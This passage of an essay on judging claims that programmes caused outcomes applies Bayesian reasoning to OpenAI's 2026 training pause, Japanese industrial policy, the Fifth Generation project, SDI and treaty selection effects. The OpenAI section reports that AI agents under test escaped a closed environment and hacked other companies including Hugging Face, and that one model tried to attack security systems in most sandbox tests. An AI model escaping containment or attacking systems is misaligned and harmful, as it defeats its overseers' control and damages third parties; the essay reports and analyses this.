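The 15% figure for a missing smoking gun applies only if somebody looked where the note would be. If the ministry refuses to open its files, the evaluator will find nothing whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at 20%. Even if she can search the files, these numbers give her only about an 8% chance of finding the note (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.03). The other 92% of the time, she should end up slightly less confident than she began. A programme that publishes only its successful searches will therefore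 look more influential than it is.

An evaluator can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, provided the pieces are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. Passing the hoop test and finding the note would give odds of 0.25 × 1.9 × 10, or 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. But if three newspapers quote the same official at the same press briefing, that is one piece of evidence, and counting its ratio three times would badly overstate its strength.

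### A programme's word about itself

Campaigns, institutes and companies usually claim credit when things go the way they wanted. Teles and Schmitt write that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance". The overstatement can be sincere, since people who have worked on something for years easily come to believe that their work was decisive.

Suppose a campaign would claim credit for a law 95% of the time if it had caused the law and 85% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so if we initially put the probability that the campaign caused the law at 20%, a claim of credit raises it to only 22%. A statement by the campaign that it had little to do with the law would be much stronger evidence. The ratio would be 0.05/0.15, or one third, and the probability would fall from 20% to 8%.

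Testimony is more useful when it includes details an outsider can check, such as the date of a meeting and the sentence an official copied into a bill. It also helps if the claim is awkward for the speaker, as when a minister admits copying the sentence. Denials need the same scrutiny, because a company that changed its plans would often prefer to say it had acted freely, whether or not a government had pressured it.

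### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause applied to the company's latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

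One of at least three explanations is that OpenAI followed its own safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Critical means, roughly, that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level.

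Another explanation is the security incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The pause may also have been a response to outside pressure. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about managing the speed of AI development. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort* names two nonprofits that supported it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. If the letter led to the pause, these nonprofits could claim part of the credit. Pressure also came from the government, since OpenAI had already delayed the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model after officials judged it too capable in certain respects, according to Fortune (2026).

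All three could have contributed, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Main cause | Timing | Internal documents | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The pause starts once tests suggest that Astra may be Critical | A safety committee's finding on Astra, dated before the order to stop | OpenAI accepts delay until it has set the safeguards, even if rivals carry on |
| Security incident | The pause starts within days of the discovery, whatever Astra can do | An incident log, a list of failed controls and an order to stop that cites them | Heavy spending on test systems, and training resumes after the repairs |
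| Outside pressure | The pause starts after the letter or after a warning from officials | Messages about the letter or the officials, and a draft announcement that predates the engineering plans | A visible gesture with little effect on releases |

#### Timing

The dates weaken the case that the framework caused the pause. If the pause had lasted two full weeks by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. There are also signs that training stopped earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the incident forced the company to pause model training. The trade outlet Forkast reports that OpenAI had paused training on the model involved.

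OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Models often practise on such tasks, so this alone would have interrupted much of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. This is OpenAI's own testimony, but it is a little more informative than usual, because a company that wanted praise for obeying its safety framework would not have needed to tie the pause to an embarrassing incident.

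The framework could still have influenced a pause that began in early August, though hardly one already under way in July. OpenAI based its finding on evaluations from "the past few days", so worrying results may have come in by 4 August. OpenAI's rules also say that it will start work on safeguards when a model merely appears likely to cross a threshold. It matters a lot whether the July and August pauses were the same one, but Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* says the company did not reply to questions about when the two-week slowdown began.

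The letter's timing also makes it a poor explanation for the pause that Altman was already describing, because its organisers published it only a day or two before the Axios report. It could have encouraged a separate pause in August, but its signatories didn't ask for one. The commentator thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the US government to help prepare tools for slowing AI development in future, not a slowdown now. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*.

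The letter was also only partly outside pressure. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Forlini points out that the company's talk of "pacing" in August echoes the letter. This is straw-in-the-wind evidence at most, because a company that had helped write the letter might well use its vocabulary whatever caused the pause. The letter probably influenced the wording of the announcement more than the decision.

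Government pressure is harder to rule out. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. We would expect an official to say this whether or not the government had privately pressed OpenAI to delay. OpenAI might also have acted in anticipation of pressure, having seen what happened to GPT-5.6.

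#### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

Most of the changes OpenAI announced are repairs we'd expect after the escape from the test environment. The company put stronger barriers around programs that run untrusted code, cut risky work off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. Some of these changes would also be sensible precautions for a model that is very good at hacking.

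The framework more plausibly caused some of the other restrictions. When OpenAI announced the finding on 7 August, it paused activities involving Astra that fell short of its new security standard. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it gives the finding as the reason. The date, the model and the stated reason all fit this explanation. But OpenAI also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework. So even by the company's account, the existing rules don't explain everything it did in August.

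There is little evidence of how much the pause and the new standards cost OpenAI or delayed its work. OpenAI says that meeting the standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. Forlini reports an outside estimate that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That estimate excludes the pause, and it is tiny beside the company's operating loss of $12.3 billion in the three months to June, which 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay to future models matters more, but OpenAI has not quantified it in its announcements. According to 刘, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

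刘 also relays a fourth explanation from online commentators, who suspect that AI companies could cite safety to hide a training run that has gone badly. OpenAI's detailed list of engineering changes is some evidence against this, but a company could have a failed run and a security problem in the same month. The run's performance records would help settle this, but outsiders can't inspect them.

#### Statements and missing records

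OpenAI's staff gave different reasons on the same day. Forlini quotes the company as telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Altman cited an earlier promise, saying that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

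These statements are compatible, since a company can have a general policy and also want to avoid repeating a particular disaster. But they don't help much to choose between the explanations. OpenAI benefits from appearing both to keep its promises and to have dealt with the incident, so it would probably have said both things whichever explanation was true.

Internal records would be far better evidence. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards. If the framework caused the pause, those records should contain a recommendation about Astra that predates the order to stop. Outsiders can't run this hoop test without the records. The order itself would be even better evidence, especially if it is dated and gives a reason. A record of the decision made before the company acted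 could have settled most of this argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies keep such records, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided, and publish a summary.

#### A rough calculation

To compare the three explanations, we multiply the prior probability of each by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. The author chose all the probabilities here for illustration, and we assume that only one of the three explanations for what first triggered the pause can be true.

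This example starts with a one-third probability each that the framework, the incident or outside pressure was the trigger. It assumes that the chance of a training pause by 30 July was 0.10 if the trigger was the framework, 0.80 if it was the incident and 0.30 if it was outside pressure. Given the pause, the probability for the framework falls to 8%, the incident rises to 67% and outside pressure falls to 25%. The emphasis on securing test environments has assumed probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.40 in the same order. Including it changes the results to 7% for the framework, 80% for the incident and 13% for outside pressure.

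The figures depend mostly on the timing evidence. A reader who thinks the July pause was a separate event should leave it out, which changes the figures to 32%, 47% and 21%. A single date from OpenAI could change which set of figures a reader accepts.

The incident probably triggered the pause, and the framework probably contributed to the limits on Astra. Even if the incident came first, the framework may have made OpenAI more cautious. A company with no such rules might have repaired its test systems and gone straight back to its largest run. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done so without the framework.

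### Did the pause change the trajectory of AI?

The pause changed OpenAI's conduct for a few weeks. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it said it planned to make Astra available soon. If the hold on the large run began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident, it lasted a little over five weeks. Some later model might then arrive five weeks late, after which OpenAI's products would be much the same as they would have been without the pause. The delay could be shorter if engineers used the time for other work, or longer if the pause disrupted later plans.

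The effect on the whole field's pace depends on whether rivals also slowed down or took the chance to catch up. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Even one competitor moving faster would offset part of any delay at the frontier.

The safeguards may matter more than the pause because they can last longer. If OpenAI keeps using an extra 20% of computing for monitoring, it could catch another escape early. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of tests modelled on the July incident, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. It attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of research, some of which must have begun before the pause.

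Some evidence suggests that the caution continued after August. Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν* describes an interview in late September in which Altman discussed OpenAI's decision not to release a new model that had done slightly worse on some safety evaluations. He said the company had made such decisions before, which makes it harder to attribute this one to the summer's events. He also said that pacing did not mean OpenAI wanted to stop building better models.

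By early October 2026, the case that the trajectory had changed was weak. It would be stronger if other developers adopted similar controls because of OpenAI's example, or if OpenAI kept its controls when doing so meant losing a lead over a rival. Seven weeks after the announcement, it was too early to expect much evidence of either.

### Is evaluation a method or a craft?

Teles and Schmitt would probably distrust many of these methods. They argue that the sophisticated tools foundations use to evaluate services, such as clinics and job training, are "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. In their view, evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement, which depends on knowing the politics of an issue, having the trust of the people involved and sensing how long a change ought to take.

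A food bank makes visible progress every day, whereas a political cause may make no progress for decades and then succeed in a month. Interim goals can be misleading, because a small early victory may satisfy politicians or mobilise opponents. Opponents also learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked for a time, but became nearly useless once everybody did it. If so, a tactic's success in one campaign is a poor guide to whether it will work in the next.

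Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge advocates instead of individual acts of advocacy. They recommend looking for "strategic capacity", an organisation's ability to read political changes, understand its opponents and adapt. In their view, funders should stay close enough to the politics to learn whom policymakers take seriously. Funders should also spread their money across many efforts, accept that most will fail, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest practical period, including whether its victories last. Teles and Schmitt suggest working like a good intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from many unreliable sources.

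In May 2011, the Stanford Social Innovation Review published replies to Teles and Schmitt's essay from several professional evaluators. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who caused a change, but said they can help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the essay overlooked a decade of new tools designed for advocacy. Lisa Ranghelli described a series of reports on advocacy groups in 13 American states. Her organisation had studied groups of organisations over five years, much as Teles and Schmitt recommend, and had checked their claims with policymakers, peers and the media.

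Teles and Schmitt were sceptical of the new evaluation tools. They said one recent guide lists 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts from which an evaluator can assemble a model of a campaign. The model looks rigorous, they argued, but the evaluator chose its parts by judgement and should say so. They added that most of the new tools pay too little attention to the people working to stop a campaign.

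Kane and colleagues argue for contribution analysis in particular. They accept that advocacy is fluid and involves many actors, and they see that as a reason to examine the other influences on a decision systematically. This answers part of the complaint about opponents, since a good list of rival explanations includes what everyone else was doing. Somebody still has to judge, for example, that an official's note would turn up 30% of the time if the claim were true and 3% of the time if it were false, and a person who knows the ministry will judge this better.

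Teles and Schmitt are right about that, but their conclusion doesn't follow. The numbers are useful because two experienced people can compare them to find where they disagree. If one thinks OpenAI's framework caused the pause and the other thinks the incident did, they may find that they disagree only about when the pause began, and then they know to ask for evidence of the date. If they offer only overall impressions, they can't narrow their disagreement this way, and a funder choosing between them may pick the one with the better reputation or the more convenient answer.

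Judging grants as a portfolio doesn't avoid the question of cause either. Suppose a foundation makes 20 grants for work on AI laws, 18 fail and two are followed by laws. The portfolio was a good investment if the grants helped to bring about those two laws, and a waste if the laws would have passed in the same form and at the same time anyway. The foundation can follow Teles and Schmitt's advice and not punish the 18 failures. But nearly all the portfolio's value depends on two claims of influence, so those claims most need a list of rival explanations and a search for evidence like the October note.

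## Government programmes said to have steered technology

People claimed to have steered technologies before AI governance existed, and researchers have had decades to check some of those claims. In the 1980s, many Americans believed that a Japanese ministry had directed Japan's technological rise, and that a computer project it backed would soon overtake the United States in artificial intelligence. Many people still believe that an American missile defence programme forced the Soviet Union to make concessions, or even brought it down. Some respectable evidence supported each of these beliefs.

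### Japanese industrial policy

Chang's *Industrial Policy* (2011) reproduces estimates that Japan's income per person grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973, against a world average of about 3%. Many observers gave much of the credit to MITI, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The best-known account was *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) by the political scientist Chalmers Johnson. *Japan's Secret* (Reason, 1986), which attacks the idea, quotes him as calling the ministry's role "central to an understanding of Japan's 'miracle'". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was persuaded, and wrote that what Americans took for an art of Japanese management was really a set of national policies from MITI.

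The claim was easy to believe because the ministry had real power. According to an account quoted in Kenworthy's *The Good Society*, control over foreign currency and imported technology let officials choose which industries would develop, and cheap finance, tax breaks and protection from imports lowered those industries' costs. RIETI's *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* says the government directed this help towards steel, shipbuilding, petrochemicals and cars. Japan then became very good at making ships and cars.

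Kiyota and Okazaki note that people used the success of some Japanese policies to argue that other countries, including the United States, should also favour particular industries. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Industrial Policy* objected that this argument needed solid evidence that the Japanese government had played the major role in its industries' success, not just a contributory one.

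#### Beason and Weinstein's test

Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, compared industries by how much help they received through subsidised government loans, direct subsidies, tariff protection and tax relief. If MITI, Japan's industry ministry, was good at choosing promising industries, productivity should have risen faster afterwards in the industries that got the most help.

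Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, explains the design and repeats it for the 1990s. Picking a winner means treating one industry better than the others, so Beason and Weinstein measured each sector's help as a difference from the average for the whole economy. For example, if the state-owned Japan Development Bank had supplied 15% of one sector's outstanding loans when the average was 5%, that sector would score 10 percentage points. Productivity growth is the part of a sector's growth that extra workers and machines don't account for:

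productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 8%, labour by 2% and capital by 10%, and labour earns 60% of the sector's income. Productivity then grows by 8 − 1.2 − 4, or 2.8%.

Beason and Weinstein used regressions to estimate how productivity growth varied with the help a sector had received one year and five years earlier. They repeated the calculation with each sector left out in turn, because a few sectors had received far more help than the rest. They also looked at fast-growing and slow-growing sectors separately.

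Beason and Weinstein found that the policies moved workers and capital into the favoured industries. But a disproportionate share of the help went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs less than doubles the output. A ministry trying to pick winners would have favoured fast-growing sectors and those with increasing returns. They found no evidence that the policies had raised productivity. In *Japanese industrial policy is not a good model for America*, published in The Hill, Beason later noted one exception, that development bank loans had a small positive effect in mining, a declining sector.

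Pinkovskiy, then an undergraduate, found no robust link between tax relief and productivity in the 1990s either, but excluding a single sector, mining, made tax relief appear to raise productivity. He suspected a fault in the tax data, which group all machinery makers together, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once he excluded those manufacturers too.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that MITI mainly backed winners, but weaker evidence that its help did no good, because governments often help an industry when it is in trouble. If coal mining would have shrunk by 5% a year without help and shrank by 3% with it, the help worked, but the data would still show a heavily subsidised industry in decline. Using help from earlier years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since officials can often see a decline coming.

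#### How much could the policies have added?

*The East Asian Industrial Policy Experience* (Noland and Pack, 2005) estimates that industrial policy raised productivity growth in Japanese and Korean manufacturing by at most 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Manufacturing made up about 30% of each economy, so the policies could have added at most about half a point a year to national growth (0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45). That is far too little to explain why both economies were growing at 8% to 10% a year. It would still be a large achievement for a government programme, since an extra 0.45 points a year for 25 years leaves an economy about 12% bigger.

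In this calculation, Noland and Pack attribute most of the growth to the accumulation of capital, skills and education, and treat industrial policy as working through productivity. But the policies may also have caused some of that accumulation. Lawrence and Weinstein (1999), in *Trade and Growth*, cite the economist Dani Rodrik's view that industrial policy mattered chiefly because it encouraged domestic investment. If he is right, the limit of half a point applies only to MITI's effect through productivity.

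Lawrence and Weinstein themselves are more critical of the ministry. They compared sectors, adjusting for how far each lagged behind its American counterpart, because copying a technology is easier than inventing one. Selective cuts in corporate tax seemed to help productivity, but they found no evidence that the other industrial policies did. Lower tariffs and more competing imports did help, and they conclude that Japan would have grown even faster from 1964 to 1973 with less protection.

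#### The replies

Ha-Joon Chang, a Cambridge economist who has long defended industrial policy, argues that these studies measure the wrong things. Much of what East Asian governments did involved no payment. They stopped too many firms from entering an industry at once, negotiated capacity cuts when an industry declined, and screened imported technology to check that it wasn't obsolete. A study of loans, subsidies, tariffs and taxes would miss these policies.

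Chang also argues that comparing sectors misses benefits that spread between them. Suppose help for steelmakers made steel better and cheaper, and shipbuilders became more productive as a result. The gain would be recorded in shipbuilding, so the comparison would make the help for steel look useless. A policy that raised productivity equally in every sector would not show up in the comparison at all. The objection is good in principle, but the little evidence on it that Noland and Pack report is unfavourable. Studies that looked for such spillovers in South Korea found that the conditions for them were generally not widespread.

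In his boldest argument, Chang asks what, if industrial policy was harmful, could have been powerful enough to offset the harm and still produce some of the fastest growth in history. He says that no country has ever grown faster than 7% a year per person for an extended period, and finds it implausible that East Asia would have done so without these policies. But his own table shows Japan growing at about 8% for 23 years, so 7% is a less firm limit than he suggests. The argument also works only against critics who think the policies did great harm, because a critic who thinks they made little difference doesn't need an offsetting force to explain the growth.

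Other supporters cite industrial output as evidence. *Japan's Industrial Policies Work but Urgent Reforms Needed* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses an index of ten countries' output in seven advanced industries. High output shows that an industry is strong, but it doesn't show that a ministry caused that strength.

Okuno-Fujiwara takes a middle position in *Industrial Policy in Japan*. He denies that the policies were critical in restructuring the economy, but says that if they mattered, it was because the ministry helped firms coordinate their plans and shared information among them. This is probably the most defensible version of the claim. Noland and Pack add that studies of public support for basic research have been more favourable than studies of the government's other tools. The matter isn't settled, and even RIETI, a research institute attached to MITI's successor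 ministry, has published the view that the effects of policy are hard to separate from those of broader economic conditions.

### The Fifth Generation computer project

In 1982 the Japanese government and the country's computer makers set up ICOT, an institute to develop a new kind of computer over about ten years. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins describes the aim as a leap past Western computing. Users would no longer have to write detailed instructions, because artificial intelligence in the operating system would work out what they wanted and do it. ICOT based its software on PROLOG, a programming language built on formal logic, whereas most American AI researchers used LISP.

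The most famous forecast that the project would succeed came from two Americans, the leading AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Their 1983 book, *The fifth generation*, was subtitled "Japan's computer challenge to the world". John McCarthy, who invented LISP, reviewed it in Reason. According to his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), they predicted that the project would largely meet its goals and warned that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a similar effort. Their magazine piece of the same title, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), opens with the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and the idea that knowledge is power.

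People took the forecast seriously because Japan had already overtaken Western companies in cars and was doing the same in semiconductors. MITI's reputation also made the new plan more believable, though the credit it had received for the earlier successes was doubtful. McCarthy noticed at the time that the project's promise of "knowledge information processing" was too vague to commit anybody to a particular level of performance.

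When the project was ending in June 1992, it had cost $400 million, missed many of its ambitious goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted, according to the New York Times report that Watkins reproduces. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said people had called it reckless at the start and were now complaining that it had not achieved such grand goals.

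The forecast was wrong mainly because it assumed that the computer industry would keep moving in the direction the planners had chosen. Their choice looked sensible in 1982, but by 1992 the industry had changed direction. The project kept to its original plan after its intended customers had abandoned that approach, because of a persistence that observers usually counted among Japan's strengths.

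The project still had some benefits. The Times reports that it trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the most valuable part was the plan. The organisers brought together Japan's experts, collected the best information from around the world, built a consensus and passed the result to industry. Treleaven's evaluation comes from the project's own archive, so it is probably generous. A shared plan is also only an output, and this one united many able people behind a technology that companies did not want.

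#### What the forecast did abroad

The Japanese project had a clearer effect on its rivals. The Times reports that a group of American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The US Defense Department began a very large programme on intelligent machines, including self-steering tanks, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. Britain started its own national programme. Western researchers could justify work in related fields by pointing to Japan, and Feigenbaum specialised in the kind of AI that such a programme would fund.

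It is harder to say how much of this was due to the 1983 book. The British government's report proposing a programme came out in 1982, so the book can't have prompted it, though Japan's announcement could have. In the United States, the book gave supporters of more spending a vivid argument, but the Times says that Japan was only part of the Pentagon's reason. The book probably helped to justify large public spending that already had other support, even though its forecast about the technology was badly wrong.

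The American response to the warning is a weak explanation for why it didn't come true. That response might explain why Japan didn't take the lead, but not why ICOT missed its own technical goals. The Pentagon's programme was also about intelligent machines, so it is unlikely to have caused the industry's move away from the kind of computing that ICOT had chosen.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

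In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into defences that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The United States never built the system Reagan described, but many people credit SDI with helping to end the Cold War. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, they argue that SDI convinced Soviet leaders that their economy could not sustain a new technological arms race, so the leaders sought concessions and eventually accepted defeat. Podvig names Peter Schweizer, Andrew Busch and Grover Norquist among those who make this argument.

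The order of events made this plausible. The Soviet Union protested loudly against SDI and made it a central issue at the summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. At Reykjavik, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme. A year later the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. There was also little evidence from the Soviet side. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, most of the literature relied on American sources, and Podvig adds that Soviet officials' recollections contradicted one another.

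#### Evidence from the Soviet files

Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. They contain copies of official documents and notes made at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's later recollections.

The claim that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks can be checked with something like a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible. Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983, and a year later the government agreed to return. If fear of SDI was the reason, officials should have been discussing the programme and should have been willing to give up something to limit it. Podvig finds little sign of either. Kataev's notes cover about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983, and none of those meetings was on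 a subject that could be linked to Reagan's plan. The Soviet Union also returned to the talks with essentially the same positions on offensive weapons as before.

SDI's supporters describe a ruinous arms race, but Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it substantially increased the burden on the Soviet economy. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two huge collections of projects on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the main projects were older, including the Skif laser, which dated from 1976. Podvig thinks the defence industry attached existing work to the response to secure its funding. The leadership ordered research that would make a defence possible by 1995 if the country needed one, without committing to build it, and most of the projects never got beyond paper.

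Soviet experts also doubted that SDI would work soon. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American defence, and officials presented detailed plans in July 1987. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Decoys could hide the warheads, and other weapons could attack the defence's satellites. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that a single launch would quickly present many targets.

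Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig argues that they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their weapons without first getting limits on SDI. He says SDI had been an obstacle to disarmament and had strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted an arms race. Some of their projects long outlived SDI. In 1990, engineers tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences, and Russia tested it again in 2004.

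The history of Skif suggests that the talks affected the weapons more than the other way round. In 1985 the government told the industry to hurry a test version of the spacecraft into orbit. By early 1987 Soviet leaders were worried that it would embarrass their negotiators, and officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft was launched in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

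#### The strongest case for SDI

Defenders of the programme may reasonably answer the point about money by saying that a government can change course because it fears the cost of a future race, before it has spent anything. Podvig himself says that Soviet leaders were seriously concerned about SDI and the burden of military spending. They were also prepared to give up the deep arms cuts discussed at Reykjavik over SDI, which is hard to explain if they thought the programme was trivial. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has studied memoirs, Soviet documents and interviews with decision-makers. He writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he believes SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, though he also found a history of deception and misunderstanding.

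Kataev was an adviser on the defence industry, so his papers should be very good evidence about weapons programmes, but they may record much less of what Gorbachev privately feared. The lack of supporting evidence in them therefore counts heavily against the claim about spending, but less against a claim about Gorbachev's state of mind.

Gorbachev's offer at Reykjavik fits both explanations. He might have offered cuts because SDI frightened him, or he might have wanted cuts anyway and regarded SDI as an obstacle. His response to Reagan's refusal is better evidence. If SDI was forcing concessions out of him, we would expect him to offer more in return for limits on it. Instead, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for limits in 1987, when it had a plan to defeat the system. The timing fits growing Soviet confidence at least as well as it fits a further concession.

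SDI clearly took up a great deal of Soviet attention and prompted work on countermeasures. It may have given Gorbachev another reason to want to escape the arms race. The evidence that it forced particular concessions is poor, and the evidence that it caused the Soviet collapse is even poorer. Podvig gives more credit to the arms talks, but that claim of influence needs the same scrutiny.

### Errors the cases share

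The simplest error is to credit a programme because success followed it. Japan would have grown after MITI's policies whether they helped, did nothing or slowed growth a little. The Soviet collapse followed SDI, but it also followed a fall in oil prices, a long war in Afghanistan and Gorbachev's own reforms. Officials can make this mistake about their own work. Noland and Pack describe a model by the economist Mikhail Klimenko in which a government favours the wrong industries, sees them perform fairly well and becomes more confident in its choice, without ever seeing how the neglected industries would have done.

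A rival's alarm is usually only weak evidence that a programme works. It shows that the rival has noticed the programme, but governments have to prepare for a threat before they know whether it is real, so a rival would probably protest whether or not the programme was going to succeed.

Some people in a rival country may also benefit from alarm about a programme. American researchers could use Japan's project to ask for money, and the Soviet defence industry used SDI in the same way. How strongly a country protests may therefore depend on who is competing for its budget, and the same may be true when a government objects to export controls on chips.

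These claims also lasted partly because people looked for evidence in the wrong place. Records are often easiest to find in the programme's own country or office, but the outcome seldom occurred there. Histories of SDI based on American sources could describe what Reagan's officials intended, but the decisions those officials hoped to influence took place in Moscow. Similarly, a list of MITI's powers doesn't show what Japanese companies would have done without them.

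Critics of these programmes can also overstate their case. Beason writes in The Hill that Japanese industrial policy "was not successful", but comparing sectors on four kinds of government help can't rule out benefits from coordination or benefits that spread across the economy. ICOT's missed goals also don't show that the Fifth Generation had no influence, since it trained engineers and other governments spent money in response.

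Overstated claims can also affect later decisions. Podvig's *Shooting down the Star Wars myth* warns that the legend of SDI sustains an illusion that missile defence is the way to make the world more secure. If he is right, a government might pay for a new system partly because it wrongly credits SDI with a victory.

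## Agreements said to have restrained technology

Japan's industrial policy and the Strategic Defense Initiative were meant to advance technologies. Other programmes try to hold a technology back, usually by getting the people who could develop it to promise not to. Because the parties choose whether to promise, it is hard to tell whether such an agreement changed their conduct or only recorded what they already intended to do. A country with no use for a weapon loses nothing by renouncing it, so a treaty can be widely obeyed without changing what its members do.

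A selection effect makes a programme look more influential than it is, because those who join already meant to act as it asks. Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty against a weapon. Sixty of them never wanted the weapon, and 55 of these join. The other 40 want it, but five of them join too, perhaps to please an ally, and two of those five drop their plans because of the treaty. Of the 60 members, 57 (95%) end up without the weapon, compared with five of the 40 non-members (12.5%).

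The treaty's supporters could truthfully point to a gap of 82.5 percentage points. But 55 of the 60 members, or 91.7%, would have gone without the weapon anyway. If Y₁ is the share of countries that refrain with the treaty and Y₀ the share that would refrain without it, the gap has two parts:

gap = (Y₁ − Y₀ for members) + (Y₀ for members − Y₀ for non-members)

82.5 = 3.3 + 79.2

Only the 3.3 points are the treaty's effect on its members, and the rest is selection. The treaty may still have been well worth having, since two fewer countries have the weapon. It changed the plans of two of the five members that had wanted the weapon, though this effect looks small when averaged over all 60.

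### Screening and constraint

The best-known dispute about selection in treaties concerns a monetary rule. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty commits countries that accept it not to restrict current international payments, such as an importer's payment to a foreign supplier. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to impose such restrictions, after allowing for other differences. She thought governments kept this commitment because breaking it would damage their reputation with markets.

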